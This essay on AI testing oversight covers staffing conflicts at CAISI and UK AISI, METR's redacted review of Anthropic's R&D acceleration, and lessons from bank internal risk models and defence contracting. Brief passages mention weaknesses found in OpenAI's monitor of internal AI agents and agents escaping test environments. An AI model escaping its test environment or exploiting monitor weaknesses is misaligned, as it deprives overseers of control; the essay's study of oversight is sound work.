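The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI in April 2026, four days after Burns took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

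A government could reasonably keep a developer's former employee from running the unit that tests both that developer and its rivals. Toynbee's research suggests that loyalty to the former employer would be strongest in the first few years. But the administration does not seem to have applied a general rule. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, is still CAISI's head of AI safety. He left OpenAI in 2021 and then ran a non-profit research group, so a rule about recent employment could explain the difference in treatment. Hostility to one company explains it just as well, and would make the removal a case of politicisation.

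Kupor's background is different. A venture capital firm holds stakes in many companies, so a former partner may favour the industry's growth without favouring any one developer. Sriram Krishnan, another former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, served as a senior AI policy adviser, as Common Dreams notes. Kupor's distrust of fixed rules is common among technology investors, but it is also the policy of the president who appointed him, and his career alone is not enough to establish which shaped his view.

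Some people hold both jobs at once. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, to advise it on technology:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer
- Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer and by then an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab

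The conflict-of-interest law that Druyun broke covers an official's current employer as well as a prospective one, so it would stop a reservist from working on a contract with his own company. General advice about what kinds of software the Army should want is harder to police, and it may be worth more to the company.

Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team before joining the British government, is both chief technology officer of UK AISI and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Her advisory role gives the institute's findings a direct route to the prime minister. But it also means she helps to judge the models while advising a prime minister whose government has signed an agreement with OpenAI to seek investment in British data centres. The tension between her two public jobs may matter more here than her past work for OpenAI.

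Many officials have also moved from government to the AI industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American testing unit, joined Anthropic in March 2025, seven months after the unit signed its first agreement with the company. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* lists other Biden officials there, including Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. The headline presents the moves as a way to continue a political fight, while the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, sees the companies as hedging their bets by hiring Democrats who may hold power again. The group's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more than 100 former senior officials now in the industry. It defines the industry to include chipmakers, consultancies and investment firms,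 and it does not give the number of comparable officials who went elsewhere.

None of this shows that Kelly or anyone else softened a test. To find out, a researcher would have to compare how the same official treated a future employer and its rivals, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did with a million patent applications. The testing unit has made far fewer decisions. Transformer also reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the unit from publishing its assessments of models.

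### Could an agency manage without insiders?

No government has tried to test frontier models without people who have worked at the developers, so the evidence is indirect. Transformer counts CAISI's small staff among the strongest technical talent in Washington. Yet the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Both bodies employ former OpenAI staff, but UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the people. Hiring insiders is therefore not enough to make a testing body effective. Some experts can also come from outside the developers. In September 2025 UK AISI chose a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as its interim director.

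A complete ban on insiders would still be a mistake. A handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about how developers train the newest models, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly. Research on careers also suggests that a ban would remove a reason to work hard. Kempf expects a broad ban on moving to the industry to reduce analysts' effort more than a narrower rule against joining firms whose products they had recently rated. The equivalent narrow rule for people who come in from industry would keep them away from their former employer's models. Toynbee's findings imply that this restriction should last longer than the usual one or two years.

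The US has been moving away from restrictions on appointees' conflicts of interest. In their first-term ethics pledges, Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden all required appointees to stay out of business involving their former employers for two years. Trump has issued no such pledge in his second term. Shaw (2026) found several former White House staff lobbying the agencies they had just left.

Longer waiting periods would probably reduce leniency less than closer supervision would. In simulations based on their estimates, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that extending the ban on contacting one's old agency from one year to two would cut leniency by only 0.5%, because staff can keep their salaries just below the threshold that triggers the ban. Doubling the chance that an agency catches and reprimands a lenient official would halve leniency but shrink the supply of recruits by 4.1%. In a testing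 unit, closer supervision could mean having a second tester with no tie to the developer review each finding, and keeping a record of every change between the first draft and the published report.

These precautions require enough staff to replace anyone who is recused. A large agency can give a former Anthropic researcher's work on Anthropic's models to a colleague, but a unit with CAISI's budget may have only one person who understands a particular kind of test. Because there are so few developers to examine, recusing that person from one developer's models can remove them from a large part of the work. The unit must then either accept the conflict of interest or rely on what the developer tells it.

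## Why does relying on the developer's expertise and computing weaken the overseer?

That reliance matters more because a testing unit cannot easily check what the developer tells it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares AI testing with the work of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs cars into walls with dummies inside and publishes the results. Anyone who doubts a crash result can buy the same car to check it, but an unreleased frontier model is stored on computers that its developer controls. The developer also knows how it trained the model, how the model behaved in internal use and which faults its engineers suspect, an imbalance that economists call information asymmetry.

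### The price of silence

Information asymmetry can leave an overseer ignorant, and it can also give a firm a reason to bribe the overseer to hide what it finds. Laffont and Tirole (1991) showed this in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, using a model of a legislature, an agency and a regulated firm. Only the firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The legislature must offer terms that would keep a high-cost firm in business, so a low-cost firm can pose as a high-cost one and keep the difference. To prevent this, the legislature employs an agency that understands the industry better. The agency sometimes finds proof that costs are low and sometimes finds nothing. It can hide proof but cannot invent it.

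If the agency reports its proof, the firm loses the extra profit. If the agency keeps quiet, the legislature cannot tell whether it found anything, and the firm keeps the money. The firm would therefore pay for silence, up to the full amount at stake. It can rarely pay in cash, and the favours it can offer, such as a future job, are usually worth less to an official than they cost the firm. The share of the cost that reaches the official is the efficiency of the favour. The state prevents collusion only if

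reward for reporting ≥ firm's stake × efficiency of the favour.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator finds a flaw that would delay a model's release and cost the developer $200m, and favours are worth 20% as much to the evaluator as they cost the developer. The developer could offer favours worth up to $40m to the evaluator, so the state must make an honest report worth at least that much to the evaluator. That $40m is four times the regular annual budget of the American testing unit. The state could instead impose a long ban on working for the developer. If this cut the 20% share to 5%, the state would need to offset only $10m. The state could also reduce the developer's loss, for example by letting it release the model on time with the dangerous ability switched off. If the loss fell to $30m and the share stayed at 20%, a reward of $6m would be enough.

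The main remedy in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* is to reduce the firm's stake in what the regulator finds, but this also weakens the firm's incentive to perform well. For an ordinary regulated firm, reducing the stake means a contract that reimburses more of its expenses, so it gains less from hiding low costs but also less from cutting them. Similarly, a developer that loses little when testers find a flaw has less reason to prevent flaws.

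The model also departs from Stigler's view that an industry acquires its regulation. In the working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making*, Laffont and Tirole deny that regulation simply goes to the group with the highest willingness to pay. Only a group that gains from the legislature's ignorance has reason to capture an agency that can hide evidence but not invent it. Campaigners who want a flaw made public may care about it as much as the developer does, but they gain nothing from the agency's silence. The developer also gains little from that silence if the legislature can learn about the flaw from somebody else, which is a good argument for having more than one tester.

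The model is too optimistic about AI testing in two ways. First, it assumes that the agency finds its evidence independently. A developer can often decide what the testers see, and it does not need to buy their silence about a flaw they had no chance to find. Second, the model assumes that a favour is worth less to the recipient than it costs the giver. Early access to the next AI model costs a developer very little, but a testing unit cannot do its job without it, so this favour could be worth much more than it costs. Even a conscientious director who wants to keep testing therefore has a reason to be tactful about the last result. On the other hand, the model leaves out professional pride, and most evaluators would presumably refuse to bury a serious finding whatever they were offered.

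### What the developer supplies

An overseer's access to a developer's models can easily lapse, as Britain found in September 2026. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had not given UK AISI its newest model, Mythos 5.1. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the decision led to fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

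The interruption was short. On 12 October, Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had given an assurance that the institute would keep its early access. In December, a Foreign Office minister told MPs in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". But because the testing agreements are voluntary, Britain could only ask for access to continue. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, calls the arrangement a system of patronage that depends on the good grace of American companies and perhaps of the American government.

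Testing also takes a great deal of computing. Developers measure model use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a thorough evaluation can use enormous numbers of them. METR, the non-profit evaluator that the FTC is investigating, says on its home page that AI companies have given it access and tokens. Testers who run a model on the developer's own servers may also reveal which dangers they are testing for, unless the developer has agreed not to look at the tests.

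In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it expects outside evaluators to have expertise, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. The same announcement gave a METR team "employee-like access", which Anthropic presents as a way to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people on the team use company equipment and workspace. They are financially independent of Anthropic, but this makes it harder to call them operationally independent. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Other people can check a repeatable test themselves instead of taking the evaluator's word for the result.

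### How much can public testers do for themselves?

A testing unit with enough money could buy its own computing and hire specialists to design its own tests. The American unit, CAISI, has far less money than its British counterpart, UK AISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at $10m a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer counts about $15m for 2026, which makes the British budget almost six times as large, because it includes half of a $10m loan that CAISI receives over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund. Both calculations imply a British budget of roughly $80m to $90m a year. The $10m figure is the better guide to the long run, because the loan will run out.

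UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, so its budget per person is somewhat less than twice the American unit's. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress in the summer of 2026, would raise the American unit's funding to $20m, the most a House spending ceiling allows. That is still about a quarter of the British budget. A draft of a broader bill would authorise $100m, but Transformer thought it had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

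ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the unit more money and support. This is some evidence against blaming developers for the unit's small budget, though it does not rule out quieter lobbying by other companies.

Developers' published reports on their models give a rough measure of what UK AISI and CAISI achieve. Recent reports include UK AISI's findings but not CAISI's. This is weaker evidence of a difference between them than it looks, because developers choose what to include and CAISI may have told them about flaws in private.

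The head of NIST has been filling in as the unit's director since Fall resigned. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the unit's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the unit influence and money. Neither the developers nor the federal government is legally required to act on the unit's findings.

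### METR inside Anthropic

The best-documented case of an outsider depending on a developer's information is METR's work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, and involved no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

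Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Their evidence included a composite of benchmark scores, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the conclusion depends heavily on the other evidence.

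The public cannot see most of that other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but must trust METR about what it contains.

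Anthropic says it made the cuts because the details could help other developers go faster. This concern is serious, since faster rivals would worsen the problem METR was studying. But it is a reason not to publish the details, and Anthropic has also used it to withhold them from legislators. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full text in late November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, while accepting that the cuts make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

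Byrne (2026) replied the same day, pointing out that a committee could still receive a commercially sensitive report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature stays uninformed because the agency hides something. Here METR had not chosen to hide anything, but legislators were still uninformed. American legislators could go further than a letter by having Congress subpoena Anthropic, a proposal by the writer Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz (2026) supports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

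Access also allowed METR to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. A private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The 1.97 figure is consistent with the public statement, but that statement gave readers no idea how close to two the company was.

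How close the models were to the early-warning threshold mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

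Readers of the public report had to trust Anthropic's summary of its own figures. Bank supervisors were in a similar position when they relied on banks' own risk models.

### Outsiders who disagreed in public

METR's record is also the best evidence against the worry that dependence weakens an overseer. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Three months later, Anthropic still opened its internal data to METR.

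Other developers did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome results either. Bot Mutiny notes that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents and reported weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Heavy redaction is also not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

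These cases show that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still criticise it. They are less reassuring about government testers. Unlike a government, METR does not buy chatbots, host data centres or promote exports, and it negotiated the right to say when a company had censored it. The American unit currently cannot publish at all. METR's main finding was also not very damaging to Anthropic, which broadly agreed with it. White's letter cites the speed of progress as the reason for Amodei's public call to "pace the frontier". A finding that threatened a profitable release would be a harder test of the relationship.

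METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic ended the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

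## What happened when financial regulators relied on firms' own risk models?

Since the late 1990s, financial regulators have let large banks use their own statistical models of risk, called internal models, to calculate how much capital the rules require. Capital is money from shareholders rather than lenders, and it absorbs losses first. Shareholders earn a higher return when a bank has less capital, as long as nothing goes wrong, so the bank gains when its model produces a low estimate of risk. The case for internal models is that requiring a fixed percentage of capital treats sound and reckless loans alike, and that a bank knows its own loans better than any official does.

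### Value at risk and the bargain of 2004

Value at risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example in one ten-day period out of a hundred. A firm might hold $10bn of securities whose typical daily move (the standard deviation) is 0.3%. If one day's move doesn't affect the next, the typical move over ten days is 0.3% times the square root of ten, or about 0.95%. If the moves also follow a bell curve, a loss exceeds 2.33 times the typical move about once in a hundred periods. The firm's value at risk is therefore 2.33 × 0.95% × $10bn, or about $220m.

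The 0.3% comes from past prices, so a firm that measured it over a calm period might get 0.15% and halve its value at risk. The $220m is also only the smallest loss in the worst 1% of cases. A portfolio that would lose $250m in those cases can have the same value at risk as one that would lose $5bn. Mortgage securities can behave like the second portfolio because they pay steadily while house prices rise and lose a great deal of value when prices fall.

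Before 2004 the SEC supervised the brokerage subsidiaries of the big American investment banks, but no agency supervised the parent companies. A brokerage calculated its net capital by taking its net worth and deducting a fixed percentage, or haircut, from the value of each type of security it held. Its net capital had to stay above a minimum. The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) let large brokerages replace the haircuts with loss estimates from their own models if their parent companies agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. This arrangement was called the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme. The models had to use a 99% confidence level and a ten-day period, and the firm had to multiply the result by at least three.

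The firms had two reasons to accept. European Union law could restrict their European business unless a home regulator supervised the whole group, and accepting would shrink their deductions. *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (Kwak, 2012) quotes the SEC's estimate that the deductions would fall by about 40% on average.

The rule's origins look suspicious under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The SEC wrote that the new method "responds to the firms' requests", and securities firms, banks and their representatives sent 17 of the 20 comment letters it received. One commenter questioned the use of models that would lower capital, and some doubted that the SEC had the legal authority to adopt the rule. The final version allowed even smaller deductions than the draft might have, though it required brokerages to notify the SEC if their capital before those deductions fell below $5bn.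 But the SEC also gained the right to examine parent companies, a power Congress had never given it, and an official with no sympathy for the industry might have taken the same deal.

### Bear Stearns

Seven groups joined the SEC's programme. The Federal Reserve already supervised Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, so the SEC directly supervised the other five, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, with a staff of about 25. Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, won approval in November 2005. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that it was running out of cash, and lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided emergency money through JPMorgan that Friday, and by Sunday JPMorgan had agreed to buy the firm.

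*SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), which the SEC Office of Inspector General produced after Senator Charles Grassley asked for an investigation, reported that Bear Stearns met the SEC programme's capital and liquidity standards even in its last week. This was based on the firm's own figures, which the auditors did not recalculate. In early March, Bear Stearns had about $21bn in cash and easily sold assets, when the standard was $5bn. The SEC's liquidity test assumed that a firm might lose its unsecured loans for a year but could always borrow against good collateral. In November 2006, Bear Stearns began arranging secured loans that lenders would be committed to provide, which prepared it for something closer to the real crisis than the SEC's test did, but not well enough.

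SEC staff had seen many of the dangers. They knew Bear Stearns had been adding to its mortgage securities for years and had at times exceeded its internal limits, but they did not try to limit the holdings. They knew its borrowing was high, but the programme set no ceiling on the ratio of assets to shareholders' equity, which was about 33 to 1 before the collapse. They also knew the firm's checks on its mortgage models were weak. Its risk managers specialised in exotic derivatives while the business was moving into mortgages, the people who validated the models shared a desk with the traders, and key risk managers left when the firm most needed them.

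Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the auditors, concluded that Bear Stearns's mortgage models should have been reviewed before the subprime crisis, but that the review was still unfinished when the firm collapsed. He also found that the firm used value at risk more for reporting to regulators than for managing its own risks. The figures it sent to the SEC came from the risk managers' models, while the traders appear to have relied on their own models. A regulator that bases its rules on a firm's internal model expects to see the numbers the firm acts on, but the SEC seems to have received figures used mainly for reporting.

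In 2006, while following problems at a Bear Stearns subsidiary, SEC staff identified the kinds of risk that became the subprime crisis less than a year later. They did not press Bear Stearns to reduce its exposure or test itself against a collapse of the subprime market. The audit shows that the staff had identified many of the problems and then done little about them. This is more troubling than the account in American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*, which described the programme as having failed to identify problems before it was too late.

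The SEC was also lax about the checks meant to make reliance on internal models safe. Inspectors were supposed to verify a firm's risk controls before the commissioners let it use its own models, but the commissioners approved four of the five firms before the inspections were complete. They approved Bear Stearns before the inspectors had sent their letter listing its deficiencies. In March 2007 the SEC moved responsibility for these inspections from one office to another. Each office then thought the other was responsible for dealing with the problems left over from the Bear Stearns inspection, and neither carried out another firm-wide inspection before the collapse.

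The 2004 rule also required outside accountants to report on each firm's risk controls. SEC staff let the firms' internal auditors do this work instead, and the Inspector General found no explicit authority for the change. The staff explained that the outside accountants feared liability and would agree only to a box-ticking review, whereas internal auditors could examine whether the controls were adequate. The change may have produced a better review, but it replaced an independent check with one by the firms' own employees.

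### Who was to blame?

In the audit, Inspector General David Kotz said he was not claiming "any specific or direct connection" between the SEC's poor oversight and the firm's failure.

The division that ran the programme agreed with 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it but called the report "fundamentally flawed". It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers or anyone who ran Bear Stearns, that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff, and that the auditors had relied on informal notes. It mainly argued that a run by lenders, rather than a shortage of capital, brought down Bear Stearns. It said its staff had applied the international standards conservatively, and that those standards did not allow for lenders refusing good collateral. It also said that the firm had made progress in reviewing its mortgage models, and that dictating the firm's business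 strategy was not the SEC's job. Kotz replied that the division had seen two drafts, that the auditors had dropped one finding after its comments, and that the division had left two sets of written questions unanswered.

A run can destroy a firm with plenty of capital, but lenders tend to run from firms whose assets they distrust. In 2008 they distrusted mortgages most, and the SEC's staff had watched the firm accumulate them.

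In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), SEC chairman Christopher Cox concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work", because firms could opt out of the programme whenever they liked, which weakened its mandate. By the time he ended the programme on 26 September 2008, Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch was selling itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

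Cox's explanation is only partly convincing, because the staff had more leverage than it suggests and hardly used it. The division told the auditors it had always believed it had broad authority to make a firm raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. Leaving the programme would also have hurt the firms, which needed a group supervisor to satisfy the European Union. Yet the auditors found no sign that the division had formally required or informally pressed Bear Stearns to raise more equity before March 2008.

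None of this proves capture. The audit contains no evidence that Bear Stearns lobbied the staff to leave it alone, and a small team that treated compliance with a formula as proof of safety would have behaved the same way even without capture.

### Did the 2004 rule remove a cap on borrowing?

A popular account blames the rule more directly. In August 2008 Lee Pickard, who had run the responsible SEC division in the 1970s, wrote that the old rule had limited a brokerage's debt to about 12 times its net capital, and that Bear Stearns could not have borrowed so heavily under it without much more capital. The New York Times covered the story that October, and prominent economists and legal scholars then repeated it. Many people came to believe that the SEC had let borrowing jump from 12 to 1 to 33 to 1.

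Lo (2012), in a review of 21 books on the crisis, argued that it was a mistake to say the 2004 rule had lifted a 12-to-1 limit on borrowing. The 12-to-1 figure was an early-warning level for a limit of 15 to 1, which covered only unsecured debt and did not apply to the large brokerages. The large brokerages had to hold net capital of at least 2% of what their customers owed them, and the 2004 rule did not change the 12-to-1 test. Heavy borrowing was also not new. GAO had compared four of the five investment banks and found that three had assets of at least 28 times their equity in 1998, a higher ratio than in 2006.

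Kwak accepts that the permitted ratio stayed the same but points out that the rule changed how a firm calculated its net capital. Smaller deductions left a brokerage with more net capital on paper for the same portfolio, so its parent company could move the surplus into other businesses and expand them without raising new money. Kwak adds that borrowing rose at every one of the firms after 2004, but admits that it is unknown how much of the increase came from the rule. Kwak also argues that 1998 is a poor standard of safety because the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed that year. The SEC reduced the capital that firms needed if they used their own models, as it said at the time it expected to, but the claim that it abolished a cap is false.

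### How a small change in an estimate lowers required capital

The same year, the Basel Committee, a forum of central banks and banking regulators, agreed on rules known as Basel II, which extended the use of internal models from trading to ordinary lending. Under the internal-ratings approach, a bank estimates each borrower's probability of default (PD) over a year. For mortgages it also estimates the loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan it would lose if the borrower stopped paying. The regulators supply the formula:

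required capital = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ]

G turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, and N turns a position back into a probability. R is a correlation that measures how much borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time, and regulators fixed it at 0.15 for home mortgages. The N term is the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts PD because the bank should cover ordinary losses from its provisions and income. With R at 0.15, the square root of R times G(0.999) is about 1.20, and the square root of 1 − R is about 0.92. The table applies the formula to a mortgage with an LGD of 20% for two estimates of PD.

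| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the bell curve, G(PD) | −2.33 | −2.58 |
| Add 1.20 and divide by 0.92 | −1.23 | −1.50 |
| Default rate in the very bad year | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Subtract ordinary defaults | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Multiply by the 20% loss | 2.0% of the loan | 1.25% of the loan |

Cutting the estimate by half a percentage point lowers the required capital on $10bn of these mortgages from about $200m to about $125m, even though the borrowers and houses are the same.

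A supervisor would find it hard to catch this by counting defaults. Under the formula's assumptions, mortgages with a true PD of 1% default at a rate of only about 0.58% in the median year, because a few terrible years raise the average to 1%. The rate is 0.5% or lower in roughly 45 years out of 100, so a bank that claimed a PD of 0.5% could look honest for a long time.

### Did banks shade their models?

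Models built on data from good years would have underestimated defaults after 2007 even if banks had used them honestly, so researchers had to separate deliberate underestimates from honest error. Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the introduction of Basel II in Germany, where banks moved their loans to internal models one portfolio at a time. Actual default rates on loans under the models exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending officers knew about risks missing from the estimates sent to the regulator.

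*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined banks' value-at-risk estimates for their trading. At the 99% level, a bank's loss should exceed its one-day estimate on two or three trading days a year. The study found that after a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its estimates more often in the following quarter, especially when the whole financial system was under stress. Honest errors might also cluster in a crisis, but the study found further evidence of a motive to under-report in how banks responded to the Basel rules. These rules raise the multiplier on value at risk in steps as a bank's past excess losses accumulate, so the reward for under-reporting changes abruptly at known thresholds, and banks' reporting fitted that pattern.

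*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the risk estimates that banks reported at the same time for American loans they had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, even though the loans were identical. A bank's estimates also became more favourable when its own capital was low, which a consistently optimistic model would not explain.

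In all three studies the firms that most needed a low estimate tended to produce one, even though regulators had to approve the models.

The Basel Committee's main response was the output floor, agreed in December 2017. Countries are phasing it in, and the European Union began in 2025. Once the floor applies in full, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, cannot fall below 72.5% of the amount calculated using the regulators' standard percentages. For a typical mortgage of 60% to 80% of the house's value, the standard method requires capital of 2.4% of the loan, so the floor is about 1.74%. If a bank held only such loans and the floor were the only backstop, halving its estimated probability of default from 1% to 0.5% would lower the requirement from 2.0% to 1.74%, rather than to 1.25%. The floor would remove about two-thirds of the gain from shading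 the estimate. A separate minimum for capital as a share of total assets, which does not depend on the models, would constrain such a bank even sooner.

The floor penalises banks with safe loans by denying them full credit for that safety. The regulators accepted this because they could not reliably tell which banks were being truthful.

### Frontier AI developers set their own thresholds

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety policies in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches specified levels of dangerous ability. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish such policies but leaves them to choose the thresholds. Developers also choose the tests for crossing those thresholds and much of what happens afterwards. This gives them more freedom than banks had under Basel II, when regulators fixed the formula, the correlation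 and the one-in-a-thousand standard, and banks supplied the estimates.

It is also harder to find evidence that a developer has been too optimistic. Borrowers default every year, so a bad credit model is eventually exposed, but nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk against a record of past catastrophes. The most useful substitutes are smaller failures, such as agents escaping their test environments, and comparisons like the one Plosser and Santos made. The developer and the government could each have an evaluator test the same model for the same ability. If the developer's results were lower mainly when crossing a threshold would delay a release, honest disagreement would probably not explain the difference. An equivalent of the output floor would be a minimum set of safeguards for every model above a certain size or test score, whatever the developer concluded about it.

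The Trump administration has chosen a different approach, which Curi calls "corporate self-policing". It relies on the White House Accord's audits and board reports. Kupor thinks securities law gives these real force, presumably through the threat of lawsuits.

Anthropic's disclosures provide some support for this, since the company was more candid about AI-accelerated research in its securities filing than in its August risk report. The risk of misleading investors is a plausible reason, although the company's view of its coming models may also have changed.

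Bear Stearns is a less encouraging precedent because it was a listed company with a board and full disclosure duties. It filed its annual report for 2006 in February 2007. SEC reviewers sent questions about its subprime mortgages in late September, after two of its hedge funds had collapsed, and the firm began adding details to its public filings in October. The published version of its written reply to the reviewers had gaps in more than 100 places. The head of the reviewing division maintained that the review was timely and had improved disclosure, while the SEC Office of Inspector General thought it came too late to help investors as it should have. Securities law required Bear Stearns to disclose information, but it did not stop the firm from accumulating mortgages.

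Liability can also weaken the audits on which Kupor's argument depends. The accountants who would offer the SEC only a box-ticking review feared the same kind of lawsuit that is supposed to make AI audits effective. The SEC's managers added that no substantive standards existed for auditing a firm's risk controls, so an accountant who went beyond an agreed checklist had little to cite in court. Auditors of frontier AI developers also have no settled standard for deciding whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Unless someone writes one, the safest course for an auditor is to agree with the developer on a short list of checks and report only on those.

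## What does defence contracting show about dependence on a few suppliers?

The Pentagon relies on its contractors for information, as bank supervisors relied on banks, but also for the weapons themselves. The contractors in turn rely on the Pentagon for much of their income, since hardly anyone else is allowed to buy a fighter jet. The government can demand a great deal at the start of a programme, when several firms want the contract. Once it has chosen one and organised its bases, spare parts and training around that firm's product, switching becomes expensive, and the firm knows this gives it more bargaining power.

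Suppose a rival could maintain a fleet of aircraft for $800m a year, but switching to it would cost $2bn in drawings, tools and retraining. Spread over the ten years the fleet has left to fly, that adds $200m a year. The original maker can therefore charge nearly $1bn a year, about 25% more than the rival, and keep the work. Economists call this hold-up. A buyer can limit the overcharge by keeping the cost of switching low from the start.

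### From 51 prime contractors to five

A prime contractor deals directly with the government and hires subcontractors. In the 1990s the number of American aerospace and defence primes fell from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) counts the remaining suppliers of particular weapons.

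| Weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

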